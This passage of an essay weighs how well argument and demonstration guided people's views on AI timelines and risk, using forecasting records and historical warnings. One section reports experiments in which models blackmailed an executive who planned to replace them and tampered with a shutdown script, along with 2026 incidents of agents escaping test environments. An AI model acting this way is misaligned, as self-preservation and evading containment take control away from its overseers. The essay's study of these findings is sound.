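| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters much more. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same burst of progress in language models, so it is more reasonable to count them as roughly one surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1.

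Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy, weapons and disease, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters came closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change, which made them less accurate about AI, helped them with hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

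Participants who did well on the short-range questions gave about the same risks of catastrophe for 2100 as those who did badly, and every correlation was close to zero. So someone who foresaw the progress in AI has earned some trust on the timing claim but hardly any on the danger claim.

These groups are only rough stand-ins for the two kinds of convert. Many of the experts had heard the arguments about AI risk, but the AI experts among them also worked with the technology, so their better forecasts could have come from either source. The superforecasters mostly relied on how quickly the world usually changes, rather than waiting for demonstrations and then changing their minds, and all gave their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that people who took theoretical arguments about AI seriously were, as a group, no more mistaken about its progress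 than people who distrusted those arguments.

Yudkowsky also made his own forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021, he and Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, gave their probabilities that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, which Christiano wrote up in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano 8%. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's and about seven times the superforecasters', which counts in his favor, but only slightly. One commenter thought at the time that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, and another gave 30%.

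Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. It would raise his credence in transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He didn't give a figure for a failure, but conservation of expected evidence supplies one:

(25% − 0.08 × 40%) / 0.92 = 23.7%

So he was prepared to raise his estimate 15 points after an unlikely success and lower it about one point after a likely failure. Few people who changed their minds have left such a useful record. Someone who commits to numbers beforehand can't be carried away by the excitement of the day, and others can check whether she changed her estimate by the amount she said she would.

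Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems' medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about progress. The five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth, which they failed, was far harder than anything AI had solved. Another year's problems might have been much more informative. Christiano had already written that he would change his view less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

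### Newer records, from 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest about where AI would stand at the end of the year. They were a worried group. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If worry had distorted their judgement, they should have overestimated progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

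| End of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were about right on mathematics, a little high on software, and much too low on hacking and revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons. They most clearly overestimated how much the public would care, a question that belongs to the response claim. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later, so a year of results did little to show which group was right.

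Less worried experts have continued to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the panel's forecasts as falling far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

Some of the panel's forecasts became outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, AI scores on a coding benchmark had reached the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. In the spring of 2026, the best AI could do software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, with 80% reliability, and the experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed,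 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at just over three hours.

Someone whose forecasts keep turning out too low should raise them until they err in both directions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an idea of how far the panel has done so. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040, nine months after they had first answered the same question. On the ten-point scale, credit cards rate a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more in 2022, moved about twice as far. Among individuals, 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one.

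### What misbehaving models add

The best reason for acting on an argument before there is a demonstration is that some harms would leave nobody able to learn from them. This reason is strongest for existential catastrophe. Demonstrations can also mislead people, as Weizenbaum found when users confided in ELIZA, a program that understood nothing. Chatbots of 2023 could do far more than ELIZA, but users who inferred from their friendly manner that they were safe, or from their cleverness that they were dangerous, were making a similar mistake. Fluency alone should barely change anyone's view of the danger.

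Misbehaviour by models is better evidence. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, leading models from several companies worked as email assistants at fictional firms. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose him in most of the trials. In experiments by Palisade Research that year, some models tampered with a script that was about to shut them down.

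Wiener and Bostrom had both argued, before any such machine existed, that a system with a goal might act against the people in charge of it. Results like these are therefore partly a success for their argument, as well as a demonstration. But Anthropic's researchers had deliberately removed the milder options, and a model trained on human writing has been trained on many stories in which a cornered machine fights back. It might imitate these stories without having any lasting aim of its own.

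How far such a result should change someone's mind depends on how surprising the result would be if advanced AI were easy to control. Suppose someone gives the danger claim a 10% probability. She thinks researchers would find blackmail of this kind 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false, since they were looking hard for it. The finding raises her odds by half, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 6, which is a probability of about 14%. Finding nothing after an equally hard search would have changed her view more. She would expect that 10% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, so her odds would have fallen to a quarter of what they were, and her probability to under 3%.

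Anyone who becomes more worried when a model blackmails somebody must become at least slightly less worried when it doesn't. Some worried people say that good behaviour proves nothing, because a dangerous model might behave well until it had the power to stop pretending. They may be right that good behaviour is weak evidence, but it is still some evidence of safety.

The incidents of 2026, when AI agents got out of the closed environments in which developers were testing them, should count for more than the blackmail experiments because nobody had written a plot for the agents to follow. LeCun is right, though, that poor security explains part of what happened. Both kinds of evidence support only part of the danger claim. When an agent breaks a rule to finish a task, it shows that its developers don't fully control it. Judging whether they could control a much more capable agent, and whether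 a failure would be catastrophic, still requires reasoning like Wiener's.

### A verdict on each test

On timing, changes of mind prompted by demonstration have followed the evidence more closely than those prompted by argument, though they came late. Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter spoke out in 2023, after the public had seen what language models could do. Specialists could have seen much of it sooner, since Google announced the model that explained jokes in April 2022. AI researchers as a whole hardly changed their forecast date for human-level machines before ChatGPT, then moved it much closer, although the technology had improved more steadily than that. Good and Yudkowsky made larger errors in the other direction, naming years that passed without their predictions coming true. This comparison covers only the timing claim. The reasoning behind the danger claim was already available in books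 and papers, and the arrival of chatbots did not improve it.

Individuals moved by argument and those moved by demonstration have both done poorly at matching the size of their changes of mind to the evidence. The researchers surveyed in 2023 did best, because they shortened their timelines a lot after seeing evidence about timing and left their typical estimate of the danger unchanged. The US government reversed its policy over a model that was about seven months ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s, when, as Garfinkel complains, the arguments still had large gaps. By 2022, Yudkowsky was close to certain. Readers in the experiments changed their views only slightly after a short argument, which was sensible if they knew how often short arguments are wrong.

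Demonstration clearly does better than argument on discrimination, at least for the timing claim. Bengio's case is the closest to a controlled test, because he knew Russell's argument for more than three years before the chatbot appeared and stayed calm throughout that time. If language models had stopped improving in 2020, he would presumably have stayed calm for longer. It is much harder to name a result that would have kept Yudkowsky calm. For the danger claim, the fluent chatbots of 2023 also fail on discrimination, and the experiments on misbehaviour pass only in part.

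There is little evidence about whether people who changed their minds in either way would change them back. Bengio has become more hopeful about a technical solution, and Yudkowsky once reversed his entire view of superintelligence, though towards worry. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, have set a better example by publishing regular revisions. In 2025 they moved their dates later, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. Neither Bengio nor Hinton has returned to his old lack of concern. But nearly all the news about capabilities since 2022 has pointed the same way, so even someone who tracked the evidence perfectly would have had little reason to return to her old timelines.

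## What does it mean that early warnings went largely unheeded?

Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy were well known when they gave their warnings. Some of the most capable computer scientists of their day read the warnings and answered in print, and most of them rejected what they read. So the warnings went unheeded only in the sense that the people who built computers carried on much as before.

In about 1950, TIME's *Science* column reported that Wiener, a "longhair" three years earlier, had become a prophet to hardheaded businessmen, many of whom agreed that the revolution he predicted was under way. Others soon shared his fear for people's jobs, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes automation as a hot topic among journalists, social scientists and policymakers in the middle of the century. Even his later fear of losing control of machines reached the newspapers. Freethink's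 *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil".

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as an example, published a refutation in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that a machine has no will, that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks computers will develop wishes of their own, but the bottle factory in Wiener's example had no wishes and bankrupted its owner by doing exactly what he had told it to do.

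Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still dismissed Wiener's concern, calling it almost a paranoid obsession, and thought it ironic that Wiener had died too soon to see how unjustified it was. Computers had done little harm by 1981, but they could not yet do the things Wiener feared. Samuel also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had wrongly expected computers always to be severely limited.

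John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* angrily. He attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, called such tactics indecent. McCarthy had read him as saying that computers could never reason as well as people, and Weizenbaum quoted his own book to show that he had set no upper limit on machine intelligence. They did disagree about therapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people, and Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" people too. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to regard themselves as objects.

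Two more Stanford scientists, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, reviewed the book. Lederberg (1976) remarked that people had discussed the reviews widely over the computer networks before Stanford printed them. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that Lederberg had revised his review (by one sentence, according to Lederberg), apparently partly in response to criticism, and that McCarthy was disinclined to change his.

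### Joy's critics and the panel of 2009

Joy got a more courteous reception. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused him of tunnel vision, of foreseeing the technology but ignoring the society around it. They pointed out that forecasters in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. They also thought that futurists count "1, 2, 3 … a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

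Brown and Duguid considered worries about robots premature because robots could not learn in any significant way. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old. In Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, Michael Dertouzos of MIT similarly argued that faster chips need not be smarter ones. Both replies were reasonable descriptions of the machines of 2000. Chatbots have since made Brown and Duguid's claim about language out of date, but their argument about society does not depend on that claim.

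Brown and Duguid called the warnings of Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells "self-unfulfilling prophecies" because society, once warned, could act. But it is doubtful that Malthus's warning contributed much to the better harvests that followed. A warning can also prevent a disaster only if somebody acts on it, so a reader who concluded from Brown and Duguid that society would take care of the problem would have made their prediction slightly less likely to come true.

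The most official reply came from a panel convened in 2008 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panelists, all leading researchers, were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. But they also wanted research on how to verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was.

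The same panel was much more willing to worry about crime. It imagined malware that could learn and reason and, though it knew of no cases, recommended defensive research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". So its members would act on an argument without a demonstration when the harm resembled something they already knew. The US government got the demonstration seventeen years later, from Claude Mythos Preview.

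Bart Selman, one of the chairs, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, had driven "blind", in Selman's words. Almost nobody had predicted this progress, since many researchers had given up on the neural networks that produced it. Years before ChatGPT, a demonstration of what AI could do had already changed the minds of some experts whom the arguments had not persuaded.

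### What the warnings caused

A few people did act on the warnings, and some of them had a great deal of influence. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes how the AAAI panel led to a longer project. The Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and later the Future of Life Institute offered jobs or funding to people who shared the concern, and a small field of AI safety research grew up around these institutes.

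The warnings also helped start the companies that now build the most capable systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and Demis Hassabis had used a Singularity Institute conference to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI the next year, partly because they did not want one company to control such a dangerous technology. Earlier that year, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

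Some critics conclude that the people who raised the alarm brought the danger closer. Altman made the same point cheerfully in February 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent and had an interest in the story, but his basic account is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much the warnings sped up AI development. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 to improve machine translation. Someone would probably have scaled it up even if nobody had worried about extinction, perhaps a few years later.

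Safety research also contributed directly to ChatGPT, the product that changed Bengio's mind. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a way to train a machine on human judgements instead of a written goal. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one from each pair. About 900 such choices taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. The researchers were working on Wiener's problem of how to make sure the purpose put into a machine is the one people want. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a program that continued text into a helpful chatbot. If nobody had heeded warnings like Wiener's, ChatGPT would probably have been a worse product and might have alarmed fewer people.

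### Why so few people acted

Perhaps most people ignored the warnings because the evidence was thin, which is a good explanation for the earlier decades. Nobody in 1965 or 2000 could show that dangerous machines were near, and Good and Yudkowsky both named dates that passed uneventfully. It would also explain why researchers took the subject more seriously once machines improved, as Selman saw them do. But thin evidence is a reason to be unsure, and the AAAI panel went further when it proposed to reassure the public. Horvitz and Selman report that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a reason to doubt that a dangerous machine was close, but it was not evidence of what such a machine would do.

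Another possibility is that the warnings came too early to offer a practical response, and carrying on is easy to defend when the only proposal is to stop and nobody knows how. Joy proposed giving up certain lines of research, but Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. Dertouzos asked how anyone could judge an invention in advance when people still could not say whether cars had been good or bad for society.

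The excuse that it was too soon for useful research became weaker over time. In the mid-2010s, Selman still saw no consensus on what to do, but he could list possible safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate programs to monitor it. By the time Bengio read Russell in 2019, the work on human feedback was two years old, so anyone who still believed it was too soon could have checked whether that was true.

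The warnings also differed from one another. Wiener feared unemployment, missiles and machines with the wrong purpose. Weizenbaum feared what people would become if they let computers decide for them. Joy feared things that copy themselves, and Yudkowsky feared extinction. Their remedies conflicted too, so a government that wanted to act on the warnings in 1976 would have had to choose among them. Good at first thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, while Weizenbaum would have been horrified by a machine that did everything people asked of it.

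People who reject the warnings still complain about this. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but that they can find "no standard argument to respond to". They are not neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They are right that the field has no standard argument, but that is a weak reason to ignore everyone in it. Doctors who disagree about why a patient is ill may all be right that he should not go skiing. And in the 1950s people listened to Wiener's fear for jobs even though he had mixed it with other fears.

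Finally, listeners had motives to dismiss the warnings. Bengio has written that accepting the argument would have meant questioning the value of his own work. McCarthy had spent his career on the project that Weizenbaum was attacking, and Samuel had written the program that Wiener was using against him. But everyone in these disputes had motives, including those giving the warnings. McCarthy thought he could see Weizenbaum's motives, and someone who has staked a reputation on predicting disaster also has something to lose if the prediction proves wrong.

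If motives had been the main cause, the people with the most to lose should have taken longest to change their minds. Bengio and Hinton had spent their careers on neural networks, yet they changed their minds within months of seeing systems that impressed them, while many people with no stake still hadn't given the dangers much thought. So motives probably made it easier for researchers to set arguments aside, but were not strong enough to stop them from changing their minds after a good demonstration. Lack of evidence alone can explain most of the neglect before about 2012, but not during the following decade, when machines were improving quickly and safety research had begun. Motive is the most plausible additional cause for that period.

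### What being ignored can prove

Suppose that people ignore 90% of true early warnings and 95% of false ones. A woman gives some warning a 10% chance of being true and then learns that nobody has listened to it. Her new credence is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.09 / 0.945 = 9.5%

If people ignore true and false warnings at similar rates, the fact that a warning was ignored is almost no evidence of whether it was true. Anyone who cites the neglect of AI warnings as a sign that they were foolish or prophetic needs a reason to think those rates are very different.

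Campaigners like to cite warnings that were ignored and turned out to be right. With these numbers, 1,000 warnings would include 90 of those. They would also include 855 false warnings that were ignored, which few people write books about.

She would learn more if people had heeded the warning, because that is rarer. They heed 10% of the true warnings and 5% of the false ones, so learning that they had heeded this one would double her odds that it was true and raise her credence to about 18%.

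Rejection after a proper examination is stronger evidence against a warning than silence is. If experts who looked carefully would reject half of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones, their rejection should lower her credence from 10% to about 6%. The AAAI panel discussed its subject for months, so its scepticism deserved some weight. But Horvitz and Selman hardly explained why the panel thought the radical outcomes so unlikely, and an outsider could not tell how many of the arguments its members had read or how carefully they had examined them.

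Neglect is much better evidence for the response claim. If governments and companies ignored a warning that was reasonable at the time, that is some reason to expect them to respond slowly to the next one, whether or not the danger is real.

### Chain reactions, spliced genes and false alarms

The 90% and 95% are invented, and we have only scattered historical cases from which to estimate real figures. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the remark in the newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes more to split. He had an argument but no demonstration, and for years few physicists took much interest.

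In 1939, after German chemists had split uranium, Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi, who would run the first chain reaction three years later, thought a chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi answered 10%, and Rabi told him that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

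Fermi's 10% may have been a reasonable credence given his evidence. His mistake, if he made one, was to act as if it were zero, and some of the people who put Russell's book aside in 2019 may have done the same. But Szilard's warning did reach President Roosevelt by October 1939, in a letter that Albert Einstein signed. Szilard feared a German bomb. Germany never came close to building one, but the letter helped to start the American project that built the first atomic bombs. In both this case and OpenAI's, the people who took the danger most seriously helped to create it.

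The best-known example of people heeding an argument early comes from biology. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some of them worried that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease, though nobody had fallen ill. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg called for a pause in certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for experiments they judged riskier. Over the following years, the feared epidemics did not come and regulators relaxed many of the rules. The scientists who worried had probably overestimated the danger, but the field gave up little by pausing carefully to find out.

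The AAAI panel met at Asilomar in 2009 partly for the symbolism, since biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Its chairs then stressed how little the two cases had in common, because the biologists had faced a sudden advance while AI was advancing slowly. Selman later added the more lasting difference that biologists can contain a bacterium in a laboratory and ban a particular experiment, while the technology behind an armed drone is also used in driverless cars.

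Individual cases can't show how often ignored warnings turn out to be true. The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that most of the cases in them are warnings that came true after nobody acted. The editors were looking for such cases, as the title makes plain, so the collections can't be used to estimate that rate.

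Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite error, false alarms. Their chapter builds on an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which gathered 88 supposed false alarms from the literature and from interviews with experts on regulation. The researchers judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. At first sight this suggests that 95% of the alarms people call false are not false alarms.

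Critics objected to how the researchers had sorted the cases. A risk could count as "real" even when no one had shown any harm, because nobody knew a safe level of exposure or because a regulator had deliberately assumed the worst. Many of the 84 were therefore undecided rather than true. The study also defined a false alarm as one that led to needless regulation, which excluded false warnings that everybody ignored. Without those cases, the study can't show how often people ignore false warnings. When applied to AI, the figure of 84 out of 88 therefore doesn't show whether Wiener or Yudkowsky was right.

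To get a real base rate, someone would have to list every serious warning about technology from, say, 1950 to 1980 before checking how each turned out.

### Waiting for the alarm

Many people who put off thinking about AI in the 2010s expected to have time later, once the signs were clear. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that the signs would never be clear enough. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when they began to cough.

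Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, and everyone takes other people's calm as a sign that all is well. He thinks a fire alarm gets people out of the building because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door.

He expected no equivalent for AGI, because every sign would be open to dispute. People far from the leading project cannot see how close it is, and even insiders misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Researchers also judge a task's difficulty by the tools they have now, though those tools can improve quickly. In 2017 a graduate student could do in a week most of what the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012.

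At one conference where famous researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a high score on Winograd schemas, which test common sense. In an example from Selman, a machine reads that a large ball crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, and must say whether "it" is the ball or the table. A few months after the conference, scores on this test jumped, though not to the level ruled out by the researcher who gave that answer. Yudkowsky's point was that people who can't say what will be impossible in two years should not be confident about what will be impossible in ten.

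He answered people who wanted to wait with an analogy from Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. He argued that anyone who still preferred to wait should at least have a schedule of what to do and when, and should have spent a couple of hours trying to think of something useful to do now.

Grace (2021) accepted much of this but not the part about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a real fire alarm was also ringing, and subjects sitting among actors still stayed in their seats. She thought alarms help mostly by waking people up, or because someone in authority insists that everyone leave. She was also unsure that embarrassment explained the original result. Students who stayed told Latané and Darley that they had taken the smoke for steam or smog, and two thought it was a gas meant to make them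 answer honestly.

According to Grace, people usually respond to danger by escalating gradually. One person asks casually whether anyone can smell something, another gets up to look, and each expression of worry makes the next less embarrassing. Concern about the ozone layer and gene splicing grew this way, starting with a few worried scientists, without any single event that convinced everybody. She agreed that fear of looking foolish slows the process. One of her remedies is for people far from the scene to write cautious rules in advance, because they don't look scared when they write them.

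The years since 2023 have borne out Yudkowsky's prediction that no sign would settle the matter. At various times people have proposed chess, Go, conversation, art and driving as the achievement that would show AGI was near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* observes that machines have now managed all of these, yet there is no general agreement that AGI is near. In 2026, LeCun and Bengio still drew opposite conclusions from the same runaway agents. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had proposed a set of "canaries", achievements that would give warning while there was still time to act. A comment in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that this works only if there is ample time between the canaries and the disaster.

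But Yudkowsky also expected the heads of the big AI laboratories to keep publicly mocking the worry almost to the end, and he thought something like a Hollywood film, rather than real progress, would set off any panic. Instead, an AI system set off the alarm of 2023. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in 2026 the heads of two of those companies called for slower development. Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, so if AGI arrives in the next few years, his forecast will look better than it does today.

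Grace's account fits the role of individuals well. She had suggested that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was closer to a fire alarm than a machine winning at Go was, because someone respected had taken responsibility for the judgement. Hinton did the same in May 2023, to much greater effect. The gradual escalation she described fits the opinion polls less well. In Pew's surveys, Americans' concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, although AI systems kept improving.

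The change in opinion since 2023 also complicates the explanations for the earlier neglect. ChatGPT gave people evidence they had lacked about how soon advanced AI might arrive, and the open letters made the worry less embarrassing by showing that others shared it. Because ChatGPT and the letters appeared within months of each other, the polls can't show how many people had needed the evidence and how many had needed to know that others were worried.

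Some people were still deciding in 2026 whether to act. In the forum post *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), a software engineer announced plans to quadruple some very small donations to AI safety and perhaps start a local campaign group. The engineer had first considered acting more than three years earlier. By the time of the post, their employer had told them to stop writing code themselves, and an AI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked an organisation. Since no agreed signal was likely to come, the engineer made the decision public, hoping that others would follow, or would offer a "sanity check" if it was too early.
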